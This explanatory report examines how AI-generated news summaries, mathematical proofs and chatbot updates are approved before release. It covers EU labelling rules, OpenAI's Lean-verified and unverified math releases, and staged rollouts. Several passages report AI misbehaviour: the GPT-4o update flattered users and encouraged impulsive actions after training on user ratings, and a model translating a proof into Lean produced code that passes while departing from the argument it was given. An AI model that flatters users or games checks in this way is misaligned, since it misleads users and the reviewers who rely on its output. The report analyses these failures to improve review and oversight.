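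The exemption also ends if an AI system makes a substantive change after the review. If an editor checks a story and the website's AI software then generates a shorter version for phones, the newspaper must label that version or have someone review it, even though the editor approved every fact in the original.

The Post's podcast would be a difficult case under these rules. The exemption for human review covers text, while AI-generated audio falls under a separate rule on deep fakes, which are realistic imitations of people, places or events. The guidelines treat a podcast that clones the voices of a newspaper's regular presenters as a deep fake, so the paper would have to disclose that the audio is AI-generated even if an editor had carefully checked the script. It is less clear whether a podcast with invented hosts is a deep fake. The text rule might not cover a personalised script, because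 "published" text must be available to a fairly large number of people. The guidelines don't count a news summary as published if a chatbot shows it only to the person who asked for it.

### When several companies handle the text

Many newspapers buy some of their material from other companies, and each party may rely on another to check it. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes how three competent suppliers could each assume that one of the others was applying the AI label, so nobody would apply it.

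Editing can fail the same way. If three companies each check a supplement and independently catch 70 percent of its errors, only 2.7 percent of the errors get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each company skips the check because it trusts the other two, every error gets through. A newspaper should then trust the supplement less than a page that one editor has read, but it may trust the supplement more because three companies' names are on it.

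According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a publisher is still the deployer when a freelancer or contractor runs an AI system on its behalf and under its control. But Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the draft guidelines generally did not count companies as deployers if they only host or pass on other people's AI content. A newspaper that buys a finished supplement and prints it unchanged might claim to be such a company. That claim would be awkward for a paper that puts its own name on the front page, and a contract specifying who checks the facts would be more useful to its readers.

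### Three ways to handle unread text

The arrangements at Politico and the Post, and the EU's rule, lead to different results when nobody reads an AI-generated text before release.

| Rule | What it asks for before release | Result if nobody reads the text | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico's union contract | Notice to the union, bargaining and human oversight | Breach of contract | The union, through arbitration |
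| The Post's terms for its podcast | Vetting by a second AI model | Release, with advice to verify the information | The Post |
| Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act | Review by a competent person and editorial responsibility, or a label | Lawful with an AI label | Public authorities, which can impose fines |

Politico's contract is the only one of the three that treats a lack of human oversight as a violation in itself. Under Article 50(4), a newspaper can publish thousands of unread summaries if it labels them. The label doesn't guarantee accuracy, as DLA Piper points out, and other laws, such as defamation law, still apply.

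Article 50(4) therefore encourages review only if the label costs the publisher money. Suppose it costs €5 to check a summary properly, and an AI label puts off enough readers to lose €2 in advertising. The publisher will save money by labelling the summary and releasing it without checking it. If readers stop caring about AI labels, the incentive to review will weaken further.

### Real review or a record of it

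Formally, the exemption rewards real review, since the guidelines explicitly reject cursory approval. But an authority that investigates a publisher months later has to rely mainly on documents, which the publisher can produce without doing much reading.

Publishers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to having appropriate policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to having someone hold editorial responsibility, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). Media companies that sign may rely on their existing editorial procedures. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) adds that signatories should document how they comply and keep the records ready for the authorities.

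The Commission says that it and the national authorities will focus on whether signatories have followed the code, while companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. A large publisher with a good policy and a complete log may therefore attract little attention even if its editors hardly read the summaries. A two-person local news site whose editor checks every fact but keeps no log could struggle to prove that the exemption applies. The code's requirements do at least scale with a signatory's size.

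Fines should be proportionate to the offence, up to a maximum of €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms). Suppose a site publishes 200 AI summaries a day, and a proper check costs €5 while a click on "approve" costs 10 cents. Clicking without checking would save the site about €358,000 a year. If the fine were €1 million, clicking would be cheaper as long as the chance of being caught was below about 36 percent a year. This leaves out the damage to the site's reputation, which could easily be worse than the fine.

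The site could avoid that risk by labelling the summaries, so it has a reason to fake the review only if the label would cost it more money than the fake review is expected to. Publishers whose readers most expect a person to have checked the news probably have the most to lose from an AI label.

### Signs that nobody is reading

A publisher or an authority can test whether editors read what they approve by comparing approval times with reading times. At 240 words a minute, an editor needs 75 seconds to read a 300-word summary and another five minutes to read the 1,200-word story behind it. An editor who approves 60 summaries in an hour has spent an average of one minute on each, which isn't long enough to read the summary, let alone check it. Approval times can be misleading if the editor reads everything first and then approves it in one batch, but the total time for the shift should still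 be long enough for the reading.

The share of summaries that the editor rejects or corrects can also help show whether the editor is checking them carefully. If 5 percent of summaries are defective and the editor catches 70 percent of those, the editor should stop about 3.5 percent of all summaries. The chance of approving 100 in a row unchanged would then be 0.965¹⁰⁰, or about 3 percent. An unbroken run of approvals could also mean that the model is unusually good, so the publisher should investigate before accusing the editor. It could plant a few wrong dates, as described for other reviewers, and see whether the editor finds them. The publisher has to record corrections as well as rejections, because a good editor will often fix a summary instead of sending it back.

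The lack of a named editor is another warning sign, although the EU's rule allows it. Under the guidelines, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold editorial responsibility, and a website can give the details in its terms and conditions. A reader then knows where to complain, but not who read a particular article. For sign-off as used here, the publisher's log should name the person who approved each item. Approvals from a shared account, or from an editor who was on holiday that day, suggest that items are approved routinely without anyone deciding whether to publish them.

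The log should also keep the approved text so that the publisher can compare it with the version readers saw. A few changed commas are harmless, but a new sentence means that a person or a model changed the story after the editor approved it.

A record of rejections is of little use if the people who reject items can't prevent their release. Judged by rejections alone, the Post's tests looked very rigorous, since the testers failed at least two scripts in three. Before testing starts, a publisher could set the failure rate that would postpone a release and give the standards editor, rather than the team that built the product, the authority to enforce it.

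## Mathematical results published before they were fully verified

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions that others are still trying to answer, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom objected right away. He lists a problem as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution himself, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts.

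Nobody seems to have found fault with the solutions themselves, but the claim about them was wrong, and a message to Bloom before posting would probably have caught the error. Over the next year, OpenAI announced hundreds of results that it said were new. A release gate should work better for mathematics than for news, because a computer can check a proof completely if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proving them step by step. OpenAI checked some of its 2026 releases this way, but only part of the largest one.

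| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI released | Main check before release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Ten attempts at the First Proof problems | Its own judgement, with some expert feedback |
| 1 August | Ten results on long-standing problems | A Lean proof of every result |
| 8 September | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | A Lean proof |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs of about 42 percent of the main results |
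| 26 October | An announcement about Yang–Mills theory, without the proof | A Lean proof, with five physicists still checking |

### Ten attempts, then ten checked proofs

First Proof uses ten research problems, whose authors already had solutions, to test whether an AI system can write proofs that hold up when experts read them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), written six days after the company posted its attempts, reports that at least five of them had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had at first believed that its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but it changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by mathematicians.

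OpenAI had therefore been confident in at least six attempts, and one of the six was wrong. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from under 1 percent to 64 percent. The process was also informal. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to clarify proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts. But the company published all ten attempts, including those it doubted, so anyone could compare the successes with the failures.

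In May, OpenAI released a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. It came with commentary from outside mathematicians. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had tried to disprove the conjecture himself, was impressed. According to commentary quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the paper did not properly credit closely related ideas in earlier work.

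The August release went through a stricter check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that its model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The company wrote, "we take responsibility for their correctness", which is a form of sign-off, but it doesn't name a person who approved the release.

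### What a Lean check establishes

In Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the software checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a step, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof should check that no such gaps remain. Quartz (2026) reports that the August proofs contained none.

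Unlike a software test, a complete Lean proof covers every case that its theorem describes. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI published a Lean proof for each of the ten results in the August manuscripts. If the formal statements and the definitions behind them match those in the manuscripts, a reader can accept the theorems without following the 249 pages of argument.

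The comparison still requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean, because a formal statement can be true and mean something unexpected. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, 3 − 5 equals 0. A formal theorem that a − b is never negative would therefore pass Lean's check but would establish nothing about ordinary subtraction.

Lean also can't determine whether an idea is new. After the August release, mathematicians told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. As with the Erdős posts, the claim was dubious even though the mathematics may have been correct. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI also had not said how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. That number matters for judging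 how good the model is, though it doesn't affect whether the proved theorems are true.

### Navier–Stokes: the code and the paper differ

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million award from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The effort began on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the model's agents found the result in about 88 hours and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. The Clay institute said that OpenAI had "apparently" solved the problem,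 but its rules require a long review before it awards a prize.

Information Age (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, and the Lean proof does not help decide who is right.

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. They first demonstrate how this can happen with a much simpler theorem: if

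p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

then p(x) is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the wrong factorisation gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and the code is correct, but the proof that the user asked to have translated is still wrong.

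One mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean theorems is in a lemma about a function obtained by solving an equation that involves a known function F. The lemma bounds the size of the solution's first m derivatives. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, because the two arguments add up an infinite series differently.

Both arguments split F into waves labelled by pairs of whole numbers, k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the size of each wave is at most about |k|^−(m + 4), where |k| is the distance of the pair from zero. Solving the equation can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m. The result is

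|k|^−(m + 4) × |k| × |k|^m = |k|⁻³

The number of waves at a distance of about r is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite. The Lean proof instead assumes a bound on one more derivative and sums terms that shrink like |k|⁻⁴. That sum is also finite, but the result is weaker because it needs a stronger assumption. Evidently it was still enough to prove the main theorem.

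The second mismatch is larger. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using one measure of the difference between two possible solutions. The Lean version uses another method and reaches a different bound, which also depends on how rapidly that difference varies in space. Neither mismatch means that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim it is. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

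OpenAI may have published a theorem with a computer-checked proof in Lean, along with a paper whose argument nobody had fully checked. Mathematicians often reuse the intermediate steps of a long proof, but someone who reuses the paper's four-derivative estimate can't cite the Lean code as verification of it.

The mismatch arises because an AI system translating a proof revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, whether or not the code follows the written argument. If the written argument has a gap, the system has to prove the theorem another way. A successful translation can therefore leave an error in the paper, and readers will be less inclined to look for it.

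An AI lab could have a model compare the two versions before release. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to find each of these mismatches, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma or bound they were worried about. They describe their own checking as delicate and highly time-consuming. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop and which no algorithm can solve. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one paper with one set of code.

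### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the papers into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability.

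Infobae reports that, by the repository's own figures, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. Information Age's count of 300 formalised main results fits this if each of the 722 manuscripts has one main result (42 percent would be 303), but not if each of the 372 families has one (42 percent would be 156). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. That is somewhat lower than the 58 percent without Lean proofs, but the representative may have been rounding or counting other kinds of checks.

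The number of problems attempted matters more for the results without Lean proofs. Suppose the model correctly solves 350 of the 4,000 problems, and for 2 percent of the other 3,650 it writes a wrong proof convincing enough to pass the company's checks. OpenAI would then have 423 apparent solutions, of which 73, or 17 percent, would be wrong. That share is much higher than 2 percent because the model failed to solve far more problems than it solved.

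OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers, and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. This is a weaker assurance than it gave in August. The quality of the writing also varied a lot. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

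Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant one of the 30 or one of the seven. If he meant one of the 30, formal proofs were much rarer in his sample than in the whole release, where the overall rate would give about 13 in every 30 manuscripts.

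Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the release, and it described at least one of the prominent results as a "serious hallucination". This may be a false alarm, since Kim and colleagues found that weaker models tend to mark some of a stronger model's correct answers as wrong. But if OpenAI ran a similar check before publication, publishing the objections and the reasons for overruling them would have been useful.

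### One sign error and three withdrawals

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

A single sign error can undermine later papers, as in this made-up example. A paper sets out to construct a curve with certain properties, and the construction works only if two quantities cancel out. The author calculates them as +q and −q, but the second should be +q, so they add up to 2q instead of zero and the paper has not shown that the curve exists. Two later papers start from this curve and prove theorems about it. The rest of their reasoning may be valid, but their conclusions depend on a curve that nobody has constructed. The theorems may still be true, and someone may find another way to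 construct the curve.

This dependence makes unchecked papers riskier as they build on each other. If each has a 5 percent chance of containing a fatal error of its own, a paper that relies on two others has about a 14 percent chance of failing (1 − 0.95³). An organisation with limited time should therefore first check the papers that many others use. Lean would normally catch a sign error like this one, since the code would not compile until the proof was repaired.

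Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says experts spotted it. If the audit found it in less than a day, OpenAI could have run the audit before publication with only a short delay. If outside experts found it, readers did the checking that should happen before release.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The company's description, quoted by Retraction Watch, lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one outdated citation. Lee says some of these problems were mistakes that invalidated the papers' results. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a "corrected statement" can mean a fixed typo or a theorem replaced by a weaker one.

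### What 3 in 722 means

Given what was known after one day, at least 3 of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 percent, were seriously flawed. This share is a minimum rather than an estimate. Including the 14 revisions raises it to 17 of 722, or 2.4 percent, but some of those revisions may not have been serious.

The total number of flawed manuscripts depends on what share of them people had found by then. If they had found half, the total would be six. If they had found one in 20, it would be 60, or about 8 percent of the release. The lower detection rate is quite plausible. If a proper check takes a specialist eight hours, checking all the manuscripts in one working day would require 722 available specialists in the right fields.

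Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, also suspects that people will find more errors. Specialists could better estimate how many manuscripts without Lean proofs contain errors by closely checking a random sample of them. The 30 that Buzzard chose are unsuitable because he selected them by subject and was not auditing every step.

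The withdrawals also show a problem with counting errors by manuscript. One sign error caused all three. If nobody had yet written the two follow-ups, the count would have been one of 720, although the model would have made the same mistake.

### What mathematicians had asked for

Mathematicians had anticipated several of these problems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, warned that AI can produce plausible but wrong arguments, and that formal proofs can go wrong in the translation between human concepts and code. Hansen's team documented such a mismatch four months later. The declaration also objected to companies announcing results in press releases "on market timelines" before other mathematicians can evaluate them.

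The declaration assigns both credit and responsibility to people. In August, OpenAI referred respectfully to the signatories but disagreed about credit, arguing that claiming human authorship of a proof found entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how the proof came about. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the August results, so the two positions were close on that point. The October release is harder to reconcile with the declaration, which makes human authors responsible for correctness even if they label the work as raw data.

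After the Navier–Stokes announcement, thousands of mathematicians signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement that criticised companies for rushing out results without time to write them up properly or cite earlier work. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says OpenAI responded by contacting some mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with technical support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI has no power to stop a release. Its nine unpaid members include Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten.

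AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, a week before the 722 manuscripts, and drew on more than 600 responses from mathematicians. It begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do so anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should publish it as usual, by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands it yet, the company should release it promptly with the supporting material listed below, and fund efforts to understand it.

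| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Did not stop, and announced more results from unreleased models on 26 October |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, but said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Record later changes | Promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public |
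| Give the model's name, the prompts, the time and the cost for each result | Gave average computing use, but no name or prompts |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of the 372 families |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly what has been formalised | Formalised about 42 percent of main results and warned about the others |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve and how they were chosen | Gave the total attempted, about 4,000, but did not publish the unsolved problems |
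| Search for earlier work and write readable papers | Produced papers of uneven quality and promised to do better |
| Fund human understanding, with independent non-profits choosing the projects | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI partly followed much of the advice about disclosure and ignored the request to stop. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company said it had followed the group's guidelines, but it withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. Without the model or the prompts, outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland said that people should treat the claim as unverified until others can reproduce it. A Lean proof can't verify the claim either, because the proof is valid however the model produced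 it.

OpenAI consulted the advisory group about how to release the results. Engadget describes the results as "confirmed" by the group, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group did not endorse them, and Mediafax reports that the group said its involvement did not validate the results. Readers who saw the names of nine distinguished experts could easily assume that the experts had checked the proofs, so a company that consults outsiders should say exactly what those outsiders reviewed.

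### The case for releasing early

OpenAI argues that publishing before verification was complete lets other mathematicians start using the results sooner. Delay can also lead to duplicated work. In September, the company said that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems but did not identify them. A doctoral student working on one of them could have spent the next month proving a result that OpenAI already had. The advisory group also wanted significant results released as soon as possible, and was willing to accept some without Lean proofs if formalising them would take too long.

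Some mathematicians welcomed the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that it began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, and considered it more important than the Navier–Stokes solution. But the Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long.

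LLVM's test, whether a contribution is worth more than the work of reviewing it, is also useful for mathematical papers. A correct proof of a famous conjecture easily passes, even if it is badly written. The case for reviewing a paper that only might contain such a proof is much weaker, because a specialist may need days to find out that it doesn't.

Townsend proposed a compromise to Retraction Watch, as Infobae also reports: given mathematicians' scepticism about AI, OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. About 300 results could then have appeared on 6 October with strong evidence that they were true, and readers would have known where to start. The three withdrawn papers would almost certainly have waited for a later batch, and formalising them could have revealed the sign error.

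This would have delayed the rest, but it's hard to know by how much. Formalising the Navier–Stokes result took 17 hours, with a large and undisclosed amount of computing power, while the Yang–Mills proof took more than a month. OpenAI could also have published a list of the problems it believed it had solved, with a plain warning that the remaining proofs were unchecked. The doctoral student would then have known to ask about the problem. But a company may be reluctant to publish a list of problems that a competitor could solve first, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google were also reporting advances in mathematics.

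### Yang–Mills: the claim came before the proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models had written a proof of existence by 9 September. OpenAI then waited for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October.

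This was more cautious than the procedure for the 722 manuscripts. When OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, it gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, led by David Gross, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. On the same day, the company published its model's output on two other well-known problems.

However, OpenAI released the claim while holding back the proof. Newspapers could report that an AI system had made progress on a Millennium Prize problem, but mathematicians outside the committee had nothing to check. A comment below the critical blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* compares this to a preprint site that publishes extraordinary titles and abstracts while withholding the papers. The advisory group called for the details to be made public immediately. If the physicists had found a fatal error, OpenAI would have had to retract a claim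 already in the news for days or weeks.

On 10 November, the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that committee members had checked that the code corresponded to the problem. They still withheld the written proof, which they did not claim to "fully understand". Within hours, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable explanations. About a month after the announcement, the committee released the 1,147-page proof in response to the controversy. It defended the delay, saying it had felt responsible for checking an important claim before distributing it.

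The committee was right to compare the code with the problem, since Lean cannot do that. But people can disagree about the comparison even when they accept every line of code. Mathematicians usually try to construct such a theory as the limit of a series of approximations. A compactness argument can show that some of the approximations approach a limit, but may reveal little about the limit itself. The official description of the prize problem, by Jaffe and Witten, does not accept this "weak existence" as a solution unless the author also establishes properties of the limit.

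*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI proved this weak form, so its claim to have solved part of the prize problem was misleading. The committee, which included Jaffe, concluded that the model had cleared the first of the problem's two hurdles. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which is compatible with either view. The dispute is over whether the theorem in the code is the one the prize requires, so more verified code wouldn't resolve it.

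## Approving a system when nobody can read each answer

Experts can take months to check a published proof, but nobody can read a chatbot's answers, or a phone's summaries of news alerts, before users see them. The organisation has to approve the system instead. It can test the system on a sample of questions, compare the results with a threshold, release it to a few users, monitor it and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

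Even a very accurate system can make a lot of errors. At a million answers a day, an error rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 errors a day. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had asked just one question a week, the same error rate would have produced 500,000 wrong answers a week.

### Choosing the test and the threshold

Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot on its website and expects it to give a million answers a day. The bank first has to decide which errors are serious. A clumsy sentence does no harm, and the wrong opening hours may waste a customer's afternoon. But if the chatbot tells a fraud victim there is no hurry to block a stolen card, the victim could lose their savings. A single error rate would count dangerous answers and clumsy ones alike, so the bank needs a separate threshold for each kind of error.

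By the rule of three, if 3,000 test answers contain no serious error, the rate of serious errors is probably below 0.1 percent, which could still mean almost 1,000 a day. To show that there is at most about one a day, the bank would need three million test answers without a serious error. It can get the same assurance about fraud with far fewer test answers by testing only questions about fraud. If these make up one question in 1,000, and 3,000 of them produce no dangerous answer, then probably fewer than one in a million of all answers contain dangerous fraud advice.

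This works only for dangers that someone at the bank has thought of, and only if the test questions resemble real ones. A tester might write, "My card has been stolen. What should I do?", whereas a customer might ask about a loan and mention in passing that they don't recognise three payments.

Like a publisher, the bank should set its thresholds before testing and not leave them to the product team. If the bank already has a chatbot, it could require the new version to be no worse than the old one, which avoids arguing over how many errors are acceptable. But a small test can easily miss a decline. If the error rate rises from 2 to 3 percent and the bank tests each version on 1,000 questions, a standard significance test will fail to detect the increase about 70 percent of the time.

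Requiring the new version to do at least as well as the old one on every measure can block a good version. With 50 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of looking worse by luck, a good new version has a 92 percent chance of failing at least one. Someone then has to decide which failures matter, and a manager who wants to launch can usually find a reason to dismiss them.

### Releasing to a few users first

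In a staged rollout, the bank would offer the new chatbot to a small share of customers before everyone else. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong phone number for blocking a card in 0.1 percent of its answers, and one in 50 customers who get the wrong number complains. The bank decides to withdraw the chatbot after the third complaint, and the withdrawal takes a day.

| Share of customers | Errors per day | Average time until third complaint | Errors before third complaint | Errors during withdrawal | Total errors |
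|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 15 days | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| 10% | 100 | 1.5 days | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 3.6 hours | 150 | 1,000 | 1,150 |

On average, the chatbot makes 150 errors before three customers complain, however many customers have it. The benefit of starting with few customers is that far fewer people get the wrong number while the bank is withdrawing the chatbot.

But the first stage has to last long enough for complaints to arrive. After two days at 1 percent, there is still about a two in three chance that nobody has complained. If the bank takes the lack of complaints as a good sign and releases the chatbot to everyone, starting small will have given it almost no protection.

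Who gets the system first also matters. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) described a preview for a small group of trusted partners, which the company held at the US government's request before general release.

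Trusted partners are a sensible first group of users if the main worry is misuse. A random sample of users is better for finding ordinary errors, because a security team won't ask the questions that a lonely teenager or a confused pensioner would.

### When to withdraw

Monitoring requires a threshold too. Suppose the bank normally gets 20 complaints a day about wrong answers, and that they arrive independently. If it investigates whenever there are 25 or more, it will have a false alarm about once a week. If it waits for 35, it will have a false alarm less than once a year, and still have about an 80 percent chance of noticing on the first day if errors double. A 25 percent rise could easily go unnoticed for weeks, so the bank should also look at weekly totals.

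Customers also don't complain about errors that please them. A customer may well give a thumbs up to a chatbot answer that praises a terrible investment. So the bank also needs to audit a random sample of conversations, with the customers' permission.

Withdrawal is quick only if the organisation has kept the previous version in working order. Some releases can't be withdrawn at all. Before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed a model that anyone could have downloaded and run. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Nearly all of the checking of a downloadable model therefore has to happen before release.

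Even when withdrawal works, it doesn't correct the answers users have already received. If the bank knows which customers got the wrong phone number, it can at least send them the right one.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

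OpenAI checked new versions in four main ways. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff tried the model informally by talking to it, which the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version.

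OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, reward signals are used to score a model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

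A simple calculation shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the scores are

honest: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The flattering answer wins if w is more than a third. Suppose w starts at 0.1 and two changes each raise it by 0.15. Training still favours honesty with either change alone, when w is 0.25, but favours flattery with both, when w is 0.4. The combined model therefore needs its own test. OpenAI tested the combined version of GPT-4o, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy.

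Offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it launched because users had responded well.

### Why the numbers won

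The testers' impressions were vague, and OpenAI had no rule for how much unease should stop a launch. The A/B results were clear, but they measured only whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used similar ratings to train the model, so it was partly checking whether the training had worked as intended. Tests have the same weakness when the model that wrote the code also writes them.

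A hypothetical example can show how misleading the good result was. Suppose 100 of 1,000 updates have a hidden behavioural fault, and testers sense something wrong in 60 of those and in 180 of the 900 sound updates. Of the 240 updates that worry the testers, 25 percent are faulty.

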